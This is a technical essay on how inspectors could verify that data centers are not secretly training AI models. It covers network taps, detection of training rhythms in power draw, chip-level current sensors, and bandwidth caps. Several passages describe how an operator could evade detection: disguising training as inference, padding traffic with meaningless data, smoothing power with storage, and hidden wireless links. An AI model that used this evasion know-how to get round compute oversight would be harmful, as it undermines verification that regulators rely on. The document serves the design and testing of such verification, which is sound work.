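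A tap on the links between pods can detect a training run only if the run has to use those links. On Google's hardware it may not have to, since a single TPU pod is large enough to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days without sending any gradients outside the pod.

Taps would be difficult to add inside the pod. The shortest links are copper, and the longer ones send light in both directions through the same fiber at the same wavelength. The parts that separate the two directions weaken the signal, as do the pod's optical switches, leaving little light for a splitter to take. An operator could install different transceivers but would then need more optical switches.

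A byte counter at the pod's edge would be worse than useless for detecting such a run, because training would produce less traffic there than serving. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, reading that much text over 60 days takes

15.6 × 10¹² × 4 bytes ÷ (5.2 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 12 MB/s.

If the same pod served customers at the rate in nacicankaya's example, its more than 9,000 chips would send about 3.5 GB/s, too little to set off an alarm for heavy traffic. The inspector would instead have to ask why so many busy chips were producing so few answers, and the operator could respond by sending out meaningless data.

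Hashes would make that deception much harder, since the operator would later have to show which requests had produced the data. A tap on the storage network could also record the training text going in and the saved copies of the weights coming out. At two bytes per weight, the finished model would be an 810-gigabyte file. To send it secretly past an edge tap, the operator would need to use whatever hidden channels remained. With good countermeasures, nacicankaya guesses, these might carry about 100 bits per second, so sending the file would take around 2,000 years. Carrying it out on a disk would be far quicker, so the inspector would also have to control what leaves the building.

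The edge tap would make a trained model hard to remove or to use for undeclared work, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop the training itself. The tap may be enough for a treaty mainly concerned with the use of new models, but it would provide weaker evidence that a developer is keeping a promise like Anthropic's to delay pretraining.

Nvidia's racks have a similar gap, because their fastest links are copper and a splitter cannot tap them. According to nacicankaya, the planned rack with 576 GPUs could pretrain a model of today's frontier class on its own, but that seems too pessimistic. By the earlier arithmetic, 72 B200s would need about 18 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, so 576 of them would need more than two years. The new rack's GPUs will be faster, but frontier models now take far more computation than Llama 3.1 did. To finish quickly, a developer would have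 to combine many racks, and the gradients passing between them would cross optical links that an inspector can tap.

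## Reading training from the power meter

A training run that stays inside one pod sends no gradients past a tap at the pod's edge, but it still affects the site's power draw. At every step, the accelerators stop most of their arithmetic while they exchange gradients. When thousands pause together, the site's power draw falls, then rises again when the next step begins. An inspector could look for this pattern with a meter on the incoming supply, because the operator's software cannot change the meter's readings.

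### Why training has a rhythm

A GPU draws close to its maximum rated power during the forward and backward passes, but can fall almost to idle during the all-reduce. No copy of the model can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so all the GPUs compute and pause together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that operators overlap some communication with computation, but that most training jobs still have a significant pause at the end of each step. Saving a copy of the weights causes further, less frequent pauses.

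*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on a rack power supply design, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80 percent within milliseconds. Across a whole site, the drop is a smaller share of total power because CPUs, switches and cooling keep running and the GPUs do not all pause in the same millisecond. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a drop of about 30 percent.

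The length of a step sets the frequency of the rhythm. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per step, or 0.1 to 1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). Choukse and colleagues found that power readings from racks of H100s during a large production job varied mostly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that there can also be a faster flutter of 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power part of each step.

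Inference has no shared timetable. The software that serves a model adds new requests to the batch and removes finished ones at every decoding step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Serving units also do not wait for each other, and their rises and falls partly cancel. The combined fluctuation of M independent units grows only with the square root of M, while their combined power grows with M. If each of 1,000 units fluctuates by 40 percent of its peak power, the site as a whole fluctuates by

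40% ÷ √1,000 ≈ 1.3%.

If the same machines trained one model together, the 30 percent drops would coincide and the site's power would fall by 30 percent at every step.

### Swings at real sites

Meta reported instant changes in power use "on the order of tens of megawatts" while training Llama 3, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale*. The cluster had about 30 megawatts of computing equipment. Choukse and colleagues expect the largest training jobs to cause swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts.

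The rhythm can also be seen from the grid. Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centers, kept about a year of fast grid measurements that showed power rising and falling at roughly 0.40 Hz. Engineers first took this for a stability problem. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) attributes it to the data center's own workload but does not identify the job.

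Utilities worry about these swings because long transmission lines and turbine shafts have natural frequencies in or near the same range. In 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida produced a 200-megawatt oscillation at 0.25 Hz. The oscillation reached New England at 50 megawatts and lasted 18 minutes. Southern Company, a US utility, therefore limits a large customer's power variation to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and to 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz.

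### How operators smooth the swings

One solution is to keep the GPUs busy with useless arithmetic during the pauses. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. A small program runs alongside the training job, draws up to about 800 watts per GPU and backs off when it starts to slow training. It reduced training performance by less than 3 percent, and Meta reports that the training pulses disappeared from the site's power. Oracle runs a similar program on real training jobs, described in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

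Nvidia's GB200 can also enforce a minimum power level in hardware. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90 percent of rated power and found that the job used 10.5 percent more energy. Oracle says the smoothing features built into some Nvidia racks wear out after one to two years, depending on use.

Energy storage wastes less. Capacitors or batteries charge during the pauses and discharge when the GPUs resume. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a power supply with 65 joules of storage per GPU. In a test on one rack, the average peak draw from the building was 30 percent lower than with the previous power supply. The spikes on the chips' side of the power supply were as large as before.

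Operators have good reasons to install this equipment, so an inspector could not treat smooth readings as suspicious. But the equipment may weaken or remove the signal the inspector is looking for. Legal limits alone would probably leave enough of the signal to detect. At a 150-megawatt site that complied with Southern Company's rule, power could still rise and fall regularly by nearly 10 megawatts, about 7 percent of the site's power and several times the fluctuation in the inference example. Meta's software reduces the swings further, but even when the pulses no longer show on a graph, a regular component may remain that a more sensitive analysis could find.

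### Finding a rhythm that wanders

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program for detecting training from a whole facility's power readings. The researchers had no recordings from a large site, so they tested the program on simulated readings.

Kimpson and colleagues based their power model of training on Ko and Zhu's description. Each run has a rhythm between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and spends 55 to 80 percent of each step at high power. Step length varies randomly by about 10 percent. Kimpson and colleagues added a slower drift, because a hot GPU or a congested link can delay the whole job for seconds to hours. They wrote their own model of inference, with a steady level of power, irregular noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, and short bursts when the system reads prompts. It represents one serving unit, so its power fluctuates much more than that of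 a site with many independent units would.

In every simulated recording, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs together use a tenth of the power. The main job uses the rest, and the program has to classify that job as training or inference.

The analysis begins with a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The program divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the power S at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and compares each one with the median for that frame:

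L = ln(S ÷ median S).

A large L means that one frequency stands out. A general rise in the site's power affects the median too, so it does not count as a rhythm.

Next, the program looks for a path through the spectrogram, with one frequency for each frame. It adds up the values of L along the path and subtracts one for every step to a neighboring frequency, so a path that jumps around scores poorly:

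V = (sum of L − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, because at each frame it needs to store only the best path to each frequency. Researchers already use it to follow faint, drifting signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data.

Every recording has a best path, even if it contains no training, so the program needs a threshold score. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91 so that 1 percent of simulated inference recordings exceed it. One inference recording they show scores 0.73.

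At this threshold the program detected all the training runs when the drift was small or moderate, and 96 percent when it was largest. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent with no drift, but only 23 percent with moderate drift. An idealized test, given the exact properties of both simulated workloads, detected every run, so a better program could improve very little on these data. The larger uncertainty is how closely the simulation resembles a real site.

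The program's search range is a weakness. Meta's Llama 3 run took about six seconds per step, which gives a rhythm of 0.17 Hz, below the lowest frequency the program examines. The program might still detect such a run, because its abrupt power changes also produce weaker signals at multiples of 0.17 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs outside the range, but they note that an inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, which looks necessary for frontier training.

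### What the meter has to record

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a period τ multiplies the strength of a rhythm at frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|.

A power meter that averages over one second records no swing from a 1 Hz rhythm, because each reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase.

| Readings per second | Averaging period | Training runs detected |
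|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | nearly 100% |
| 2 | None | nearly 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Data centers' own meters may be too slow. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value every few seconds. Many grid instruments already report 30 or 60 times a second, which would be fast enough.

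An inspector should probably take more than the minimum of two readings a second. That rate is enough only if the meter has no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly. With such a filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second. Without one, fast oscillations show up as slow ones. Dominion once observed an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz for two hours, which the data center's owner traced to backup power equipment. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would have shown it at 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the range where the program looks for training.

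The equipment between the chips and the meter also affects detection. Detection hardly changed when this equipment removed half of the power swing near the training rhythm, but it fell to between 45 and 63 percent when the equipment removed 90 percent or more of the swing at around 1 Hz.

### From five minutes to a whole day

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings:

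288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day.

Over the six weeks of Anthropic's delay, one site that only served customers would produce about 120 false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings into a single decision with a much stricter threshold.

They first compare each recording's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference recordings. The result is p, which is roughly the share of inference recordings that score at least as high. They convert it into a factor

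e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the factors together as the day goes on. A typical inference recording has a p of about 0.5 and a factor of 0.7, so the product tends to shrink. A recording that beats all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, and two of them bring the product to 1,250. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000.

For a site that only runs inference, the average factor is 1, so the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. Three false alarms occurred in 2,000 simulated days of inference, or 0.15 percent, which is consistent with that limit. If inspectors monitored all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database and none was training, the five-minute rule would produce about 280 false alarms a day, and the stricter rule would probably produce none.

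This guarantee holds only if the simulated inference resembles the site's real workload and a false alarm on one recording does not make a false alarm on the next more likely. A cooling system or power controller that cycles regularly could violate both conditions. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from recordings made at the site when it is known not to be training.

### An operator that tries to hide

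Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator that knows how the detector works and alters its training run to avoid detection. They tried eight methods at various strengths, 46 settings in all. In 43 of them, the detector still flagged at least 95 percent of the five-minute recordings.

The most effective method hid 73 percent of the recordings, but hiding a run for a whole day was harder. The stricter test caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped no matter how long the inspector watched.

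In an experiment with a small language model, training with this method also took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 percent more after careful tuning. Another method took 267 percent more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours.

A slowdown of 81 to 93 percent is a much stronger deterrent than the 20 percent that Scher and Thiergart thought a state would accept. The operator would need nearly twice as many chips to finish on time, and chips are easier to count than training steps. But the model in the experiment had only 30 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The slowdown might be different at frontier scale, and an operator might find a method that slows training less than the eight in the study.

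### Sensors next to the chip

A sensor on a GPU's power cable provides much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the supply cable of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 97 percent accuracy comes from 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other kinds of work.

Their classifier relies on the weight update, a different part of the training step from the one a facility meter detects. The update mostly moves data in memory, so power dips briefly in a recognizable way. The dip appears even when a GPU trains alone, so a chip-level sensor should also work for training that does not synchronize thousands of GPUs.

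Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training disguised as inference in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For three of them, a classifier trained on the other disguises but not the one being tested caught at least 99 percent of the recordings. For the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98 percent.

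The drawback is that an inspector would need a sensor for every GPU, or would have to move a smaller number around at random. Each GPU also produces 17,280 five-second recordings a day, so even an error rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 17 false alarms per GPU a day. The probe could be slower than the one in the experiment, however, because accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

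#### Checking what the operator declared

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. The inspector first records the permitted work, such as reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. A program learns what these recordings look like and flags anything that differs. Unlike a classifier, it needs no examples of forbidden training, which is an advantage when training is disguised in a new way.

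Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It sounded an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, to avoid reacting to a single odd reading. It caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into a day of serving, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The median delay was three seconds.

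There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the GPU was idle for most of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred during text generation, but half an hour without one is still compatible with a true rate of about six an hour, which would be far too many across a large site.

The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the idle time, which nobody could overlook. The program uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and a second set to choose its threshold. Including idle time only in the second set was a more dangerous mistake. The threshold rose so far that the program missed all 188 episodes without a single false alarm, so an inspector would have thought that everything was in order. Kimpson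 recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training work and making sure that the operator cannot train while the inspector records the permitted work.

An alarm shows only that the GPU is doing something undeclared, and scientific calculations set it off almost continuously. Recordings from one day were a poor guide to other days. A program that learned from a few minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested only one model, with 168 million weights. A commercial site that serves many models and often changes its software would need a large, frequently updated collection of recordings.

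### How much computation a meter can rule out

A total energy reading might seem to limit how much computation took place, since every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the limit is weak. They write a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ the power used for everything else. The inspector measures only P. A few expensive operations and many cheap ones can produce the same reading.

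On an Nvidia A100, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic used far more energy than eight-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied changed r by a further factor of almost two.

Suppose the inspector has confirmed that the declared work took place and used 16-bit numbers. Its cost could still have been anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The inspector has to accept any total that an honest operator could have reached at 2.19. If the work really cost 1.10, the difference could have powered hidden operations, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Let h be the declared work as a share of what the chip could do at full speed. Measured in the same way, the hidden work is at most

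h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 2.1h + 0.26.

The 0.26 comes from an uncertainty of 41 watts in P₀. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Eight-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones on this chip, so the second limit is

2 × (1 − h).

The first limit rises with h and the second falls, and they meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, therefore, the meter readings cannot rule out that the chip performed more hidden operations than it could have in 16-bit arithmetic if it had done nothing else.

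This figure applies only if every uncertainty favors the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. Kimpson and colleagues also ran a test in which an honest run and a dishonest one used the same total energy, and the dishonest run concealed operations equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Further information narrows the range considerably. Each row of the table adds to the one above.

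| What the inspector also knows | Most hidden work the meter cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| That hidden operations cost at least as much as those of a real language model | 0.071 |
| That the chip was loaded and working throughout | 0.059 |

If the inspector could instead assume that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, as pretraining usually does, the first figure would fall from 1.16 to 0.66.

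The second row is difficult to achieve. Rerunning the work gives the right energy figure only if the inspector knows the clock speed the operator used, because the voltage, and therefore the energy per operation, depends on the clock speed. If the inspector doesn't know it, the limit stays near 1, and no method for checking it is ready to use.

Even 0.059 could matter at a large site. The calculation covers one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended it to a facility. If the same share did apply to 100,000 A100s, each with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the hidden work could reach

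100,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.059 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

or 10²⁶ operations in about 21 months. An energy total would slow secret training down without excluding it. The rhythm of the power draw is the better evidence of what kind of work a site is doing, but it does not show how large a run is. That would be a problem under an agreement that allows small training runs and bans large ones.

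### What still needs measuring

No one has tried the detection method on a large facility. Companies treat power recordings from these sites as confidential, so Ko and Zhu could compare their training model with public data and engineers' experience only in general terms. The inference model has even less support, because Kimpson and colleagues did not check it against any measurements. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found only 19 published entries of field evidence on how data centers and similar loads behave on the grid, and only the Dominion record shows the rhythm of a workload itself. Researchers would learn more from a few days of labeled recordings of both training and serving at one large site than from further simulation.

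Energy storage is the most serious gap, because the simulations left out storage large enough to flatten the load. A rough calculation suggests that current hardware is already close. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 65 percent of a one-second step and 700 watts for the rest. To make the draw constant, the storage must supply

300 W × 0.65 × 0.35 × 1 s ≈ 68 joules

in each step, about what Nvidia's new power supply holds for each GPU. A six-second step would need six times as much, so slower rhythms are harder to remove. The inspector could respond by placing the meter between the storage and the chips. Nvidia's test showed that the spikes remain there, but with storage inside every rack, the inspector would need a meter in every rack too.

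Other computing work can have the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not train a model, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, a power controller that switches back and forth, and an ordinary calculation that repeats about once a second. Classifiers more elaborate than the path search mislabeled all five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. Large batches of inference with no customer waiting might look similar. A list of each site's known rhythms would help, but an alarm would still have to be checked against a second source of evidence, such as workload records or a network tap.

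Training that does not keep all its accelerators in step is harder to detect. In low-communication training, each cluster's power draw rises and falls on its own schedule, so at a shared meter the swings of many clusters would partly cancel, as those of separate serving units do. Metering each cluster separately might recover the signal. The simulations included neither low-communication training nor reinforcement learning, in which most of the GPUs may be running inference.

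## Capping bandwidth so that a facility can only serve models

An inspector who relies on traffic counts, telemetry or power readings has to infer what a facility is doing, and the operator may be trying to mislead them. A bandwidth cap makes that inference less important. The operator divides its accelerators into pods and limits the traffic into and out of each one, so that prompts and answers can get through but sending gradients between pods would take far too long.

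### From restricted chips to slower cables

In a January 2024 working paper, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips with fast links to each other and only slow links to anything outside. According to the paper's full title, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, they were looking for technical features that could exempt advanced chips from export controls. A foreign buyer could run models on a fixed set but could not easily join many sets into a training cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces a similar proposal, with a limit of 1 GB/s outside an approved pod, to a request for comment from the US Commerce Department.

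*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a fixed set of chips might work. Each chip is authorized to connect only to the other chips in its pod. A protected component called a root of trust checks that nobody has altered the firmware or added a chip, and the chips stop working if somebody has. An alternative is an adjustable cap, where each chip has a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many chips it can exchange data with, which a regulator could later raise or lower.

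Neither version would be easy to build. A chip or switch has information only about its immediate neighbors, so it cannot easily determine the cluster's size. Encrypting all traffic between chips might solve this, because a regulator could then limit how many chips receive the keys. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and a pod that never accepted replacements would shrink with every failure. A few compromised devices might be enough to connect pods that should be separate.

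Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting bandwidth in the network rather than on the chip. The operator installs equipment with a physical switch between a fast setting, such as 400 Gb/s, and a very slow one, such as 1 Mb/s. Inspectors can check the setting in person or with cameras. This works with chips that already exist, but only if inspectors can enter the data center. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could have it ready in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates external limits as feasible in the near term, but calls limits built into chips speculative.

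A government could remove a bandwidth cap as easily as install one. Governments might be more willing to sign a treaty that relied on caps, since nobody would have to damage their chips permanently, but they would also find it easier to abandon.

### A cap of one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model during most of its training. With two bytes for each gradient and 6.2 seconds for each step, a pod would have to send, and also receive,

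405 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s.

The 1 GB/s in the Commerce Department's request would therefore have been a very loose limit. If it applied to each chip, 128 chips would together have had 128 GB/s, which is almost enough for ordinary training.

Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator facing a strict cap would train with low-communication methods, exchanging gradients a hundredth as often and compressing each exchange to a hundredth of its size. The pod would then need only 13.1 MB/s. This ten-thousandfold reduction combines results from much smaller models, some of them from fine-tuning only, and Scher and Thiergart call it a large source of error.

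Inference needs much less. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 GPUs:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

Writing answers is slower and would take about 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a cap of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction. It would slow the low-communication run by a factor of

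13.1 MB/s ÷ 125 KB/s ≈ 105.

Under the cap, a training run that would otherwise take 60 days would take about 17 years. Xu and colleagues estimate that finishing in 60 days would require about 144 pods of this size, so a single pod with no outside connection would need about 24 years. Adding the other 143 pods under the cap would therefore shorten the run by only about seven years.

The operator could also use pipeline parallelism, with the pods exchanging activations, which are far larger than the tokens they represent. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods in a row, training a model that represents each token with only 5,000 two-byte numbers, fewer than a third as many as Llama uses. The cap would let through

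125,000 ÷ (5,000 × 2) = 12.5 tokens per second.

Even with hundredfold compression, the pods would process 1,250 tokens per second, whereas Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second on the same number of GPUs.

The cap looks effective against training but leaves little room for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a cap of 1 to 10 Mb/s, yet they estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would use about 11 Mb/s, which is above that range. In their four-GPU experiment, traffic from image generation peaked at more than five times the 1 Mb/s cap.

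Scher and Thiergart think compression could reduce text to less than one bit per token, which would help a facility serve models under a bandwidth cap. They also suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, which could let customers upload images while most pods returned only text. Pods that generate images or video would need a higher limit and closer supervision, and an agreement might have to ban such services from many sites.

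### Loading a model under the cap

Before a pod can serve a model, the operator has to load the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take

810 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 125,000 bytes per second ≈ 6.5 × 10⁶ s,

or 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose letting each pod use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Gradients could also pass during these periods, but would probably be of little use. At 6.2 seconds per step, a pod would complete almost 28,000 steps between openings, more than 50 times the 500 steps between exchanges in the low-communication run of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. Copies of a model that trained separately for that long would probably drift too far apart for an exchange to help much. An exception that only let data in would be safer still, because the pod could not send its own updates to other pods.

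Some developers already limit outgoing traffic to slow the theft of model weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that Anthropic's security measures include such limits. A limit that makes training impractical may still be too loose to prevent theft, because training can't proceed if every exchange of gradients takes ten hours, but a thief would wait that long for a frontier model.

### Rack-sized pods and random routing

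Lucid Computing, a company that builds verification tools, published a design in 2026 with a much higher cap. Each pod is one Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, the company's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A device at the edge of the pod limits traffic to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends every request to a pod chosen at random, and pods cannot contact each other directly.

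The cap is meant to prevent the pretraining of a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights. Such a model would not fit into one pod. Training it takes 480 terabytes of memory at eight bytes per weight, which is a low figure, and the GPUs in a rack have 13.5 terabytes. The operator would have to split the model into 36 stages, one per rack, and pass every token's activations from rack to rack.

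Three numbers determine how much the cap slows this down:

- **Tokens per second.** Training takes 2.4 × 10¹³ operations per token, because each token uses about 4 trillion of the weights. Lucid Computing assumes that a rack performs 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each rack contributes 12,000 tokens per second.
- **Stage crossings.** A token crosses the 35 boundaries between stages once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, or 70 times in all.
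- **Bytes per crossing.** Each crossing carries 16,384 numbers of two bytes, or 32,768 bytes.

The 36 racks together process 36 times as many tokens, but they also share the crossings among 36 connections, so the calculation for one rack is enough. To train at full speed, it would have to receive about 27.5 GB/s. The cap allows 0.125 GB/s, so the slowdown is

12,000 × 70 × 32,768 ÷ (1.25 × 10⁸) ≈ 220.

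Random routing makes the exchange harder because activations are useful only to a rack that holds the next stage, and a random delivery reaches such a rack about once in 36 attempts. That would raise the slowdown to a factor of about 7,800.

Lucid Computing nevertheless gives a headline estimate of a slowdown of at least 350, because it makes several assumptions in the operator's favor. It assumes that the operator can also use the rack's slower memory, which reduces the number of stages to 16, and can compress activations fourfold without harming the model. Without random routing, the same assumptions give a slowdown of only about 25, so the headline estimate depends heavily on the router. Lucid Computing wants auditors to assign pods to routers at random and to change the assignment regularly, so that the operator cannot arrange them to its advantage.

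Lucid Computing's reference run would take 440 racks about three months without a cap. The full design slows training by a factor of 350, so 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs) would need about four years. If random routing failed, the slowdown would fall to a factor of 25, and the same racks could finish in roughly three months.

An AI system, Claude, generated these estimates, and at least one of the inputs looks wrong. The calculation assumes each GPU can perform 10¹⁶ eight-bit operations per second, about twice what it can reach in ordinary training. That matches a figure Nvidia quotes for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. Correcting it would halve the slowdowns, to about 110-fold from the cap alone and 175-fold for the full design. The four-year estimate would not change, because the network, not the chips, would limit the speed.

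Nobody has built the full design or tried to defeat it. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo has a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single server tray. Lucid Computing plans to install a traffic limiter and random routing, along with other tools, on two eight-GPU servers at a government-funded research institute. The institute's team will choose how to attack them, and the results will be published even if they are unfavorable, which matters because Lucid has an interest in the outcome. The project, planned to last 18 months, could show whether an attacker can get around the equipment, but 16 GPUs are less than a quarter of one pod, too few to measure how much the design slows frontier training.

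### Why one cap is a thousand times higher

The two designs start from different pods and different customers. The table follows each calculation from tokens to the final cap.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pod | 128 H100s | 72 newer GPUs | |
| Prompt tokens per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Allowance for images and message overhead | None | Raises 1.8 MB/s to as much as 60 MB/s | 33 |
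| Cap as a multiple of expected traffic | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cap | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s | 1,000 |

Lucid Computing's pod has fewer GPUs, but the calculation assumes that each one reads 20 times as many tokens per second. The largest difference comes from images, because a customer's photograph takes up far more bytes than a written question that requires the same amount of computation. An operator that served only text could therefore accept a much lower cap than Lucid Computing proposes.

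The higher cap also makes loading models easier. A model of 6 trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 13 hours to load at 1 Gb/s, which is inconvenient but would not require an exception to the cap.

### What operators would have to change

Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod could only run inference, which would considerably change services built around agents. To search the web or run code, a model would have to output a description of the task. Software outside the pod would carry out the task and return the result as a new request.

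The router would probably send that request to a different pod, which would lack the session's KV cache and have to process the whole conversation again. Suppose an agent's conversation grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over 50 such requests. The pods would process about 2.5 million tokens in total, about 25 times as many as a single pod would if it kept the cache. The repeated prompts would fit under the cap, but processing them would take computing power that the operator could otherwise sell. Random routing would also overload some pods while others had spare capacity. The company says it needs to do more research on the effect on performance.

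A cap would also restrict how operators arrange their hardware. An operator that runs prefill and decode on separate machines, as DeepSeek does, would have to put both sets of machines in the same pod. If a future model needed several racks per copy, pods would have to be larger, and the parties would have to renegotiate the limits.

A bandwidth cap would affect researchers more than customers. Researchers would have to move interactive debugging, fine-tuning across pods and experiments with new software to other machines. A cap would also hinder weather models and other scientific programs that run across many servers. Anthropic, which continued its research while it delayed pretraining, could perhaps have capped its serving fleet's bandwidth, but it would have needed another way to show what its research clusters were doing.

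Inspectors would have to make sure no traffic bypassed the limiter. Lucid Computing proposes opening the servers at the start to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones, and then using cameras, special enclosures and random visits. The operator would also have to declare each pod's storage. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden connection as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training, and suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals.

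The equipment could be simple. It would count and limit traffic without reading it, so customers' messages could stay encrypted and the developer would not have to share its weights. If two governments distrusted each other's devices, they could connect one from each in series, and the stricter limit would apply.

### Whether training will outgrow the caps

Skeptics argue that training will need less and less bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Ramiah and colleagues' warning that the long-term value of networking limits is "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving so quickly. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that a regulator may struggle even to count the clusters involved if developers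 spread a run over many of them, perhaps in several countries.

Scher and Thiergart accept that a cap might have to become stricter over time, but they doubt that progress will close the gap between the traffic needed to send gradients in training and tokens in inference. Their cap is far below ordinary internet speeds. One method they discuss trained models with a billion weights over links of 500 Mb/s, 500 times the cap. Their calculation already assumes that the operator has cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000. Researchers would have to cut it by a further factor of about 150 to reach the 85 KB/s that inference needs. Faster chips alone would not narrow the gap, because they would increase the traffic from both training and inference.

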